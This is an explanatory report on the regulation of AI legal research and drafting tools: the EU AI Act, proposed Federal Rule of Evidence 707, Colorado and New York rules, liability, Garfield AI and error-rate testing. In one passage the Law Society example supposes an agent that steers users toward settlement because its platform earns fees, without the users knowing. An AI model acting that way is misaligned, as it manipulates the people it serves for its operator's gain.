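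### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 8, on the justice system, covers AI that a vendor intends for judges, or people working on their behalf, to use in researching facts and law and applying the law to a case. It also covers similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

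Lawyers' own tools fall outside point 8. The buyer's law firm is not a judicial authority, and its lawyers act for their client rather than the court. The high-risk duties therefore don't apply to the agent that writes their memo, even if a judge's assistant uses the same model to research the same question about notice clauses.

Whether a tool is high-risk depends on the purpose the vendor intends, as shown in the vendor's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A vendor that advertises one research product to both law firms and courts would probably have to meet the high-risk duties for it. The rule is harder to apply when a law firm partner sits as an arbitrator and drafts an award with the firm's ordinary research tool. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a tool's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The partner's firm could therefore be responsible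 for technical documentation that it has no means of producing.

Even a vendor that sells to courts can avoid the duties if its tool poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) allows this exemption for tools that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, spot departures from earlier patterns of decision, or prepare for an assessment. A program that puts a court file into date order would qualify. Case-law search is difficult to classify, because point 8 lists legal research as high-risk, while the Act's introductory recitals list searching and indexing files as examples of preparatory work. The vendor makes this assessment itself and must document its reasons before it sells the tool. It must show them to a regulator on request but need not show them to the lawyers in a case.

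If a court's tool does count as high-risk, four articles of the Act bear on transparency.

| Article | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Software that automatically logs events while the tool runs | The vendor and the court, which each keep the logs they control |
| 13 | Instructions that state the tool's accuracy, how the vendor measured it, and its known limits | The court |
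| 14 | A design that lets people understand the tool's limits, disregard its output and stop it | The court staff who oversee the tool |
| 86 | An explanation of the tool's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | A person whom the decision seriously and adversely affects |

Article 12 comes closest to requiring an action log, but it gives vendors a lot of freedom over what to record. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For a court's research tool, the log only has to capture events that help people spot risks and monitor the system. A log of crashes and user sessions probably wouldn't be enough, though a vendor could argue that the log need not include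 every search term.

Under Article 13, the court would receive accuracy figures that vendors of lawyers' tools mostly do not publish. The Act does not prescribe a measure for legal research, so a vendor could report how often its tool's citations are real but not how often the tool misses a controlling case. The instructions must also describe any changes to the system that the vendor planned in advance, but the lawyers on either side have no right to read the instructions.

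Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help a lawyer whose client lost a case in which the judge relied on a high-risk research tool. If the ruling affected the client's rights badly enough, the client could ask the court what part the tool had played. The explanation must come from the court, so it differs from an AI system's stated reasoning, unless the court simply asks the tool and passes on its answer.

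The high-risk duties do not yet apply to court tools. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required companies that make general-purpose models to give vendors that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. This information must include the model's intended tasks, release date, size and architecture, maximum input length, licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The model maker must keep it up to date, so the vendor of the buyer's agent should learn about a new version of the underlying model, but nothing in the Act requires the vendor to tell law firms. The documentation also doesn't have to include error rates on legal work. Makers of free, open-source models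 are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Article 50 also applies to nearly every legal chatbot. It requires a company to design its chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This may protect someone who is looking for a lawyer online, but a lawyer who has bought an AI agent already knows that it is AI.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

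The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act. A proposed rule of evidence comes closest to a federal test of whether an AI tool is accurate. Rule 702 already requires an expert witness to have sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably. According to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in a summary reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), experts must also show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. The rules leave a gap for other witnesses. In Bellin's example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

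The federal judiciary's evidence committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. The committee's first draft applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony on the draft at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

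A few commenters on the draft thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice warned that the draft could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics feared that only rich litigants could afford experts to analyse a complex AI system.

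The committee then redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. A party offering AI output without an expert witness would have to show that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the system applied reliably to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system does this, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commentators had suggested unbiased validation tests. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

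Suppose a paralegal testifies for the buyer that an AI tool analysed the factory's records and put the loss from the late deliveries at $3 million. At present, a party offering an AI damages projection usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). Under the redraft, the buyer would normally have to bring someone who could explain why the tool's calculation is reliable.

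Rule 707 would not apply to the memo on notice, because legal argument isn't evidence. It normally wouldn't apply to the agent's selection of 60 documents either, since the buyer would offer the documents themselves. The article on machine-generated evidence nevertheless predicts that the rule will extend to AI-assisted discovery tools. That could happen if the supplier's lawyers offered the results of a search as evidence, for example by having a witness testify that AI read the buyer's documents and found no notice of delay. The judge would then need to know the tool's recall, because a search that finds only 60% of relevant documents is poor evidence that a document does not exist.

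*Ai Forensic Tools* predicts that a hearing under the rule would probably require disclosure of error rates, the composition of the training data and validation studies. Lawyers on both sides would see this material, though possibly only under a confidentiality order. The party offering the evidence would have to disclose it, but the tool's vendor could refuse to help. Many of the best forensic tools are proprietary, and their makers are reluctant to reveal their methods. A lawyer who expected such a hearing would therefore have a reason to choose a tool whose vendor had already published its tests.

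In May 2026 the committee recommended no action for the time being on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and planned further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules.

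One reason for the delay is that nobody has found a good definition of AI. When the committee heard from experts in October 2026, they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The redraft covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, a definition that arguably includes a spreadsheet used to forecast sales.

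Bellin looks for a solution in hearsay law, which restricts evidence of statements made outside court. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Losey's questions to a chatbot would not count as cross-examination, since a witness answers under oath and can be punished for lying.

### Colorado's law and claims about robot lawyers

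In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, which listed legal services along with jobs, housing, credit and health care. The law concerned decisions about whether a consumer gets a service, and at what price or on what terms. A legal aid office that let software decide whom to represent could have come under it. The buyer's agent makes no such decision when it writes a memo for a lawyer.

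Colorado's original law would have required developers of the systems it covered to give their customers documentation on intended uses, training data, known limitations and testing. The legal aid office would have received this documentation for its client-selection software but not for its research agent. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026 and then, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The replacement is also about automated decisions that affect people, so it does not cover research and drafting tools.

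A vendor that advertises its product falsely can face legal action anywhere in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case in 2024 against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal services. The company settled, and the order that the FTC finalized in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

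The order binds only DoNotPay, though other vendors can expect similar treatment if they make similar claims. It requires a company to have evidence for what it advertises but not to publish that evidence, so a lawyer would see only that the claim had disappeared from the website. A vendor can also avoid similar action by claiming less, as some of the companies in Charlotin's study did when they toned down their promises about hallucinations.

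A New York bill, S7263, would let people sue the company that runs a chatbot for damage caused by the chatbot giving advice that only a licensed professional, such as a lawyer, may give. A state Senate committee approved the bill in February 2026. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not protect the company from liability. The bill would not cover a developer that only licenses its model to the company running the chatbot.

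The American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life made a similar argument under existing law when it sued OpenAI in Illinois in March 2026. It alleged that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a case she had already settled. Neither the bill nor such a lawsuit requires disclosure in advance, although a plaintiff could demand the company's records once the case was under way. Both also concern people who take advice directly from a chatbot. In the notice dispute, the agent's work goes to a lawyer, who then advises the client.

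### Product liability and vendors' contracts

Suppose the buyer's agent never opens the chat messages, the memo concludes that nobody gave notice, and the buyer drops a claim worth €2 million. The buyer can sue its law firm for negligence, but it would have trouble recovering anything from the tool's vendor, even under Europe's new product liability rules.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product defective if the manufacturer refuses. For an AI agent, that evidence might include action logs, test results and version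 history. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in a contract.

This would be a strong route to disclosure if it covered the losses that legal tools cause. The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical or medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, such as family photographs deleted by an AI agent. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Its introductory recitals state that purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to liability. The buyer cannot claim compensation because it is a company and has lost only money. An employee who uses a chatbot to claim unpaid wages and loses her case cannot claim compensation either, because her loss is also purely financial.

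National contract and negligence laws still apply, and some allow compensation for financial loss. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make negligence claims easier to prove and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The disclosure provisions would not have covered the buyer's agent, because lawyers' tools are not high-risk under the AI Act.

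A law firm's contract with a vendor usually limits what the firm can recover from the vendor. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users, ChatGPT is offered "as is" and users must evaluate its output for accuracy. The terms cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A lawyer who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, however much a client lost. Some countries' laws override such clauses, particularly for consumers. A large law firm may negotiate a higher cap with the vendor of a professional product, but a sole practitioner normally has to accept the standard terms.

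A contract can also require any disclosure that no statute compels. The buyer's law firm could ask for a list of unreadable files with every memo, access to complete action logs, and 30 days' notice before the vendor changes the model. Its lawyers would see all of this directly, which is more than any of the public laws would give them. They could sue if the vendor broke its promise, although a liability cap would limit the damages.

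Firms differ in how well they can negotiate such terms and in whether they know what to ask for. The Law Society of England and Wales, the solicitors' professional body, published a guide in March 2026 to help firms choose technology. The Law Society (2026) warns that unsafe adoption of AI may expose firms to risks and describes human oversight as an ongoing requirement. The guide is voluntary, and a vendor can refuse any request based on it.

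### Regulating the service: Garfield AI

England has tried another approach by regulating an AI service as a law firm. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which licenses law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its software can write a polite reminder, a formal demand and the documents for a claim. The SRA's *Agentic AI in legal services* describes Garfield AI as the first AI-driven law firm to be authorised.

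According to its announcement, the SRA required Garfield to show that it had ways to check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of hallucinations. The software cannot propose case law and does not act without the client's approval. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the software does, and the firm must carry the same insurance as other firms.

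Forbidding case law removes the best-known error of legal AI. This is practical for small debts, because such claims usually turn on an invoice and a contract. The same ban would make the agent in the notice dispute useless for half its task. The ban also doesn't prevent errors of omission. If the software misses an email in which the customer complained about faulty goods, it may demand money that the customer has good grounds to withhold. The client has to approve the demand, but a plumber chasing a bill may not realize that the complaint matters.

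When Garfield launched, its co-founder Philip Young was checking every document himself and planned to move to checking samples. Sampling suits debt letters better than most legal work because the letters closely resemble each other. If 2% of them contained the same mistake, a solicitor who read 150 at random would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

To be authorised, Garfield had to disclose its controls to the SRA, but it did not have to publish how often its software makes mistakes. That error rate would be the most useful thing for other regulators to learn from the experiment. Garfield's solicitors can presumably inspect the software, since their firm runs it, but a lawyer for the customer on the other side sees only the letter.

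The SRA could regulate Garfield because Garfield is a law firm. English law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. A company can give general legal advice through a chatbot without a licence. The vendor of the buyer's agent would not need one either, because it sells software to regulated lawyers.

Officials are aware of the gap. Solicitors Journal's *Unregulated legal services pose challenges* reports a speech given on 30 September 2026 by Jelena Lentzos, a director at the Legal Services Board, which oversees the SRA and the other legal regulators in England and Wales. She described people turning to unregulated advisers, charities, online platforms and AI systems. Consumers expect accuracy, informed consent, human oversight, redress and data protection, but much of the existing material is "non-binding guidance".

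Lentzos questioned the assumption that regulated always means good, since 32% of people with a legal need do not get it met and regulated lawyers can be inaccessible. She did not conclude that every service should need a licence, but asked whether protections should attach to the provider, the activity or the risk to the consumer. Rules for providers cover Garfield, while rules for an activity such as drafting a court claim could also cover a general chatbot that does the same work.

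### The Law Society on platforms and procurement

On 5 October 2026 the Law Society published a report on how AI agents could change courts, tribunals and alternative dispute resolution. The report reviews developments in China, the United States, Estonia and the United Kingdom. *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) says it also draws on interviews with 19 people working at the leading edge of legal AI and 11 experts on the justice system. The report offers predictions rather than test results, and acknowledges that the justice system has not yet deployed such agents. An earlier Law Society study, *The future of agentic AI in legal practice*, covered law firms.

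The report's main concern about design is that technology companies could become the new gatekeepers of justice. If people learn about their rights mainly through commercial AI, their access to justice may depend on "private incentives, business models and invisible design choices". For example, if a platform earns a fee for each settlement, its agent might recommend settling whenever a claim looks slow, and the user would never know that an agent designed differently would have recommended going to court. Disclosing sources and error rates would not reveal this, because everything the agent said about the law could be correct. The user would need to know how the company makes money and what goals it has given the agent.

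The Law Society also worries about AI's influence on judges. If AI systems routinely choose the authorities and rank the arguments, they could shape a judgment before the judge signs it. The danger grows if judges and lawyers rely on the same products. Suppose the AI agents used by the buyer, supplier and judge each miss a controlling case 8% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same case in about one in 2,000 disputes. If all three search the same database and it lacks the case, none will find it, and the opponent's check, which has exposed many false citations, will also fail.

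The headline finding of *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026), a report by the law firm TLT, is that AI agents will compound a failing system's failures rather than fix them. The courts of England and Wales still handle more than eight million paper forms a year, after more than £1 billion of spending on digital reform. An agent that sorts incoming claims can only be as good as these records, and it would repeat a scanning error in every later step. TLT, which represents businesses in litigation, warns that early procurement decisions will be hard to reverse, so it sees a short period in which outsiders can still influence what the courts buy.

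Judges in England and Wales must already use only approved tools, under guidance confirmed on 9 October, and may not let AI decide a case. Experience in New York suggests that approval may mean less than it appears to. Williams notes that the New York courts' technology division certifies that an approved tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. The courts' policy separately treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal research and writing. New York's official documents tell legal aid programmes to track their own error rates with the remaining tools.

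The Law Society's report does not require any disclosure, but courts could require much of it through their purchasing contracts. A court could require a supplier to test its agent on a few hundred finished cases, report how many controlling decisions it missed, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. It could also insist on owning the action logs so that it can take them to a new supplier. The court has the most bargaining power before it signs, since replacing a system that already handles thousands of files is slow and expensive. Lawyers would see the test results only if the court published them, which the contract would also have to allow.

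## Who should carry which part of the burden

Whether the law should demand more from vendors depends on which errors they can prevent better than lawyers can. Law and economics scholars often start by assigning the duty to prevent harm to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party must also know enough to act. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that human oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. The buyer's lawyers have full authority over the memo on notice, but they may not know which folders the agent skipped.

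Courts hold the signer responsible so that an identifiable person answers for every filing, and they can keep doing so even where someone else could prevent the error more easily. But the loss can still fall on a client who had no chance to check the filing. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, a defence lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, and he kept filing false citations after the court warned him. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a trial, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

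### Four tasks

A vendor can have ordinary software look up every cited case and search for every quotation before the lawyer sees the memo. The vendor writes this program once for all its customers, whereas a lawyer doing the same checks spends about a minute on each case in every memo. The lawyer still has to follow up on citations the software could not find and read each case to see whether it supports the point it is cited for.

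Asking more chatbots is a poor substitute for looking up the citations. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review. *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) describes a Connecticut case in which a man without a lawyer consulted four AI platforms and still filed four fabricated citations.

The lawyer should judge an argument, because the lawyer knows the facts and what the client wants. For example, a client with a claim against its supplier may prefer a modest claim to an aggressive one because it needs the supplier's parts for another two years. No AI vendor could know that. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports a draft Florida Bar opinion that AI agents should never take depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A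 committee of the bar was due to vote on the draft in December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring.

A ban like this is easy to apply to depositions but harder to apply to an agent that sorts files. When the agent in the notice dispute leaves out chat messages, it in effect decides what counts as written notice, but to the lawyers it appears only to be searching.

Lawyers and vendors have to combine what they know to find omissions. The vendor's software can record, at almost no cost, that the agent opened none of the 6,200 chat messages, and the lawyers know that the plant manager often used chat. Without that record, the lawyers might have to sample 1,500 discarded documents, at about $3,700, to find the same gap.

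Of these tasks, individual lawyers are least suited to measuring error rates, because they see too few outputs. The vendor has the tool and could test it cheaply, but it has a reason to choose easy questions. These two problems are the main argument for a shared test.

### Supervising an agent's decisions

Lawyers who use agents may also need to change what they supervise. Meyers and Adler (2026) argue in *Who supervises the system?* that checking a system's answer is no longer enough, because lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions". Meyers chairs the American law firm Akerman, and Adler directs its AI governance. In 2012 the ABA changed "Assistants" to "Assistance" in the title of its model rule on supervising non-lawyers, and the rule's comments came to cover services that rely on technology. Meyers and Adler think the profession's rules now cover the tool but not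 the whole workflow, because the drafters had people and simple tools in mind.

In the notice dispute, the agent decides what counts as notice, where to search, which documents to drop and which cases to cite. The lawyers could review each decision as the agent makes it instead of trying to infer it from the memo. The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) reports that company lawyers at a discussion favoured a similar design, in which an agent works in stages with fixed checkpoints and limited scope at each stage.

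If the agent stops at a checkpoint to show its criteria before it searches, a lawyer can notice that chat messages are missing and add them in five minutes. After the memo is finished, finding the same mistake requires checking a sample of documents or running a second search. But the lawyer can use a checkpoint only if the vendor has built one.

Too many checkpoints would defeat their purpose. An agent that opens 900 documents makes 900 decisions about relevance, and nobody will think hard about each one. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* calls people "merely the loop's decorative trim" when they click "approve" without the time, context or expertise to evaluate a step. Pauses work best at the few decisions that shape everything after them, such as the criteria and the list of sources.

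### How many outputs a test needs

Suppose a tester checks *n* outputs and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With any higher error rate, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

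| Outputs checked, all correct | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a tool errs less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to check about 300 outputs and find no errors. If the tester finds one error, the number rises to about 475, and with two errors to about 630. Even a tool that errs in only 0.5% of outputs may need the larger test, because it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300.

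A tool that summarizes contracts well may be bad at finding cases, so the tester needs a separate set of outputs for each task. The tester also needs new sets for each version of the tool. A sole practitioner who asks an agent for ten memos a month would take two and a half years to collect 300, and the vendor would probably have changed the model several times by then.

Sharing the test saves a lot of time. Suppose an experienced lawyer needs two hours to write a question with its reference answer, and half an hour to mark the tool's output. A test of 300 questions then takes 750 hours. If a thousand firms each ran their own, they would spend 750,000 hours to learn roughly the same thing. If the model changed, a shared tester could reuse any questions where the law was still the same and spend only 150 hours on marking.

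In practice, firms run smaller tests, which can mislead. If a tool errs in 5% of its outputs and each of a thousand firms checks 30 of them, about 215 firms will see no errors and may conclude that the tool is safe. They are unlikely to hear from the other 785 because, as Williams observes, firms do not record or share these tests.

A small test can give good reason to reject a tool. According to *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced lawyers at New Jersey's public defender office put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that uses retrieval. They found hallucinations, incomplete answers and trouble with legal nuance, and the researchers called such failure rates unacceptable for criminal defence. But even if all 100 answers had been right, the office could have concluded only that the error rate was probably below 3%.

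A published test may not fit a lawyer's matter, because the task, the amount of material or the kind of documents may differ. If 15 of the 300 questions concern notice clauses and the tool answers them all correctly, its true error rate on notice clauses could still be as high as 18%. A test on clean text is also little help in predicting how well the tool will handle scanned letters.

Firms can partly make up for this by running a short trial of their own. If the tool misreads one scanned letter in five, a trial on 30 letters will almost certainly reveal the problem. The lawyers would then know the published rate does not apply to their documents.

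### What New York's rules take for granted

Williams looked for evidence of AI error rates in the court rules, ethics opinions, bar reports and training materials of New York, the US state with the most resident lawyers. He argues that these documents presuppose evidence that does not exist. The published studies measure how often a few tools fail at one point in time, but not how serious the failures are or how easily people detect them.

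Officials and trainers in New York keep asking for this evidence. Legal educators tell lawyers to find out whether a tool has "a known error rate", and experts from the National Center for State Courts tell courts to look for independent tests or run their own. One judge improvised reliability experiments while deciding a dispute. According to Williams, a state bar committee conceded that no independent benchmarks were available but still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability. On 31 October 2026, the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which include separate guidelines on supervising vendors and on agentic AI.

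Williams finds that institutions substitute procedure for the missing evidence. They write policies, run training courses, hand out checklists and require a reviewer to sign off the work. These measures are cheap, and an auditor can easily confirm that people followed them. For example, the New York State Bar Association's *Approved Report and Recommendations on AI and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026) recommends reviewer checklists, mandatory sign-off and logs of prompts and outputs. But a reviewer who ticks "output verified" still has no basis for deciding how long the check should take.

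This criticism is persuasive for long summaries and searches, where full checking takes a lot of time. It is weaker for citations, because a lawyer who will read every cited case does not need to know how many are usually false. Williams also argues that the Texas firm's policy in *Withers* did not specify how much verification the tool and task required. But the city's lead lawyer had checked none of the citations, so a published error rate would probably not have helped her.

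*Withers* better supports his point about training. He notes that the judge's sanctions included courses on AI tools, although most of the courses the city's lead lawyer had taken in 2025 already covered AI.

### Verifying everything or declining the tool

The best reply to Williams is that lawyers can comply without the missing evidence. They need an error rate only if they want to check less. Williams himself lists the alternatives: a lawyer can turn down the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts that someone has tested and the lawyer can check, verify everything, or verify what is feasible and accept the remaining risk. A lawyer who accepted that risk and filed a false citation would have little basis for blaming the lack of benchmarks.

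This is right about the lawyer's duty, but the safe choices take a lot of time and money. Reading the 40 cases cited in a brief takes more than five hours, which can use up nearly all the time the tool saved, as the verification-value paradox predicts. The problem is worse for the documents, because the buyer's lawyers could be sure that the agent had missed nothing only by reading all 90,000 that it discarded. That would cost about $220,000 and defeat the purpose of using the agent.

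Working without the tool also has drawbacks. Lawyers make mistakes too, and they scored lower than the AI products in the Vals AI test. Some clients would get no help at all. Low-income Americans already get too little help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a survey that Williams cites. A witness told the New York State Bar Association's inquiry into access to justice that AI-generated petitions helped clear 324 criminal charges for 98 people in a single day in Tennessee. A legal aid office that declined every tool it could not fully verify would give up results like these.

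Declining to use AI is also becoming less practical, because vendors now build generative AI into the research platforms that lawyers use every day. A New York task force has raised the possibility of a duty to use AI.

### Objections to mandates

Opponents of mandates argue that AI products change too fast for legislation. Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect, which supports their argument. The New York City Bar Association keeps its guidance general for the same reason. A legislature could avoid the problem by specifying the information it wants and leaving the technology to vendors. For example, a duty to report how many files a tool received, opened and could not read would have made sense for review software in 2012 and still does for agents today.

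Shared testing also helps because AI tools change quickly, so a lawyer's past experience with a tool becomes a poor guide to the current version. Williams cites research showing that performance is often unstable even when the version's name stays the same. He mentions a proposal for a "living benchmark" that testers would rerun every quarter.

A more serious objection is that compliance costs favour large vendors. At $200 an hour, the 750-hour test above would cost $150,000. That is 0.15% of annual revenue for a vendor that takes in $100 million and 15% for one that takes in $1 million. A law requiring every vendor to pay for such tests on every task would probably drive small companies out of the market. A public body could spread the cost by charging fees in proportion to revenue. Scope reports should cost a small vendor little, since the software has to track its files anyway.

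The one relevant piece of evidence suggests that testing may even help small companies. Lesser-known vendors entered the Vals AI research test, while the market leaders did not. A little-known vendor has more to gain from a good published score than a market leader does. But those vendors volunteered, and a compulsory test might affect them differently.

Mandates could also lead lawyers to check a tool's work less carefully once it has a certificate. Suppose 5% of an untested tool's citations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so that 1% of all citations are wrong and get through. If a certified tool gets only 2% wrong, but reviewers trust it and catch only 40% of the errors, 1.2% get through. In this example, certification reduces the errors that get through only if reviewers still catch more than half of the certified tool's errors.

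These numbers are invented, but the worry is realistic. Mondaq's article describes automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny) as a predictable response to real reliability. A reviewer who has seen a system give the right answer 99.7% of the time will find it hard to doubt its next answer. If that is correct, lawyers will check any reliable tool's output less carefully, whether or not the tool is certified. The lawyers in *Withers* stopped checking even without a certificate.

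The article dismisses memos that tell people to "review carefully" as theatre, and recommends random sampling and adversarial audits. A firm could occasionally plant a false citation in a draft, see whether the reviewer catches it, and remove it before filing. A certificate could also report the tester's results, such as "missed a controlling case in 8 of 100 questions on contract law", so that lawyers know which errors to check for. Nobody knows how well either measure works with lawyers.

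### People without a lawyer, small firms and legal aid

Professional verification offers the least protection to people who represent themselves, and their use of AI is growing. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector attributed to AI rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, so these figures are approximate.

Courts hold self-represented litigants to much the same duties as lawyers. In Brooklyn, a court and the plaintiff's lawyer had to spend time verifying the citations in a self-represented defendant's motions, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, some of the plaintiff's citations misdescribed real cases, and one gave the opposite of the actual outcome. The judge struck his objections to a recommendation that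 she dismiss his claims, and did not let him file a corrected version, according to National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies*.

A lawyer with a research subscription and a restaurant owner without a lawyer have the same formal duty to check citations, but the lawyer can meet it far more easily. For people without a lawyer, the company behind the chatbot is usually best placed to prevent false citations, because it could look them up before showing a legal answer. A court could also check the citations in every filing as it arrives. It should send a warning instead of rejecting the document, since free databases miss some genuine cases.

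A lookup would not make a hopeless claim stronger. Hindustan Times describes an Australian tribunal that ordered a former Aldi employee to pay A$1,230 in costs after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have realized would fail. The article mentions two unpublished American papers that found many more AI-assisted filings by self-represented people but no apparent change in how often they win. The filings still take up judges' time. A Washington state judge told Law360 that an unrepresented litigant who might once have filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes.

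Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, points out that most American lawyers work in firms of five or fewer, yet they have the same duties as a firm of 500. A large firm can divide vendor vetting among its security staff, its general counsel and a committee. A sole practitioner does it alone, and is also responsible for AI work by a paralegal or virtual assistant, even without knowing about it. Walter recommends a one-page policy, a sceptical reading of the vendor's terms and about 15 minutes every quarter on new guidance. These steps are realistic and should help protect client data, but the lawyer would still not know how often the tool misses a case.

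Legal aid organizations have the most to gain from AI but the least money to test it. In a New York survey, nearly nine in ten legal aid professionals reported little or no use of AI, although about half were at least moderately motivated to use it. Kristen Sonday of Paladin, a company that organizes free legal work, warned the state bar's inquiry of a "two-tiered system" in which well-funded organizations expand quickly and others fall behind. If each organization has to measure its own error rates, as New York's guidance suggests, the poorer ones will probably go without the tools or use them untested.

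### Comparing the designs

Reformers could combine several measures, which differ in who pays and in what the buyer's lawyers would gain.

| Design | Who bears the main cost | Benefit in the notice dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved lists and purchasing standards | Bars and courts | The lawyers avoid unsuitable tools | The list ages with every new version |
| Mandatory scope reports and logs | Vendors | The lawyers learn that the agent opened no chat messages | No information on how often the agent misreads what it opens |
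| Independent test body | Vendors or taxpayers | The lawyers learn how often the agent misses a controlling case | The test may not resemble the matter |
| Lighter duties for validated tools | Clients, when the tool fails | The lawyers can rely on a sample without fear of sanctions | Lawyers may relax too much |
| Bans on some tasks | Clients who would have paid less | The agent cannot negotiate with the supplier | Legal judgments made during a search are hard to spot |

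Lists of approved tools would help small firms most, because those firms could stop vetting every vendor themselves. Walter wants bar associations to maintain such a list. The New York State Bar Association suggests that each legal aid organization sort its tools into approved, restricted and prohibited, but its criteria mostly concern data retention and licensing, so a tool could qualify and still miss one controlling case in five. A bar association could list only tools whose vendors publish test results and provide scope reports. This would not require a statute, and a vendor that refused would lose only its place on the list.

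Insurers could apply similar pressure. According to Walter, some already require a written AI policy for coverage, and The Legal 500 reports that some adjust prices and coverage limits based on a company's AI controls. Requiring a policy is another case of accepting procedure in place of evidence. But insurers see claims from many firms, so they could learn which tools lead to losses if firms report which tool they used.

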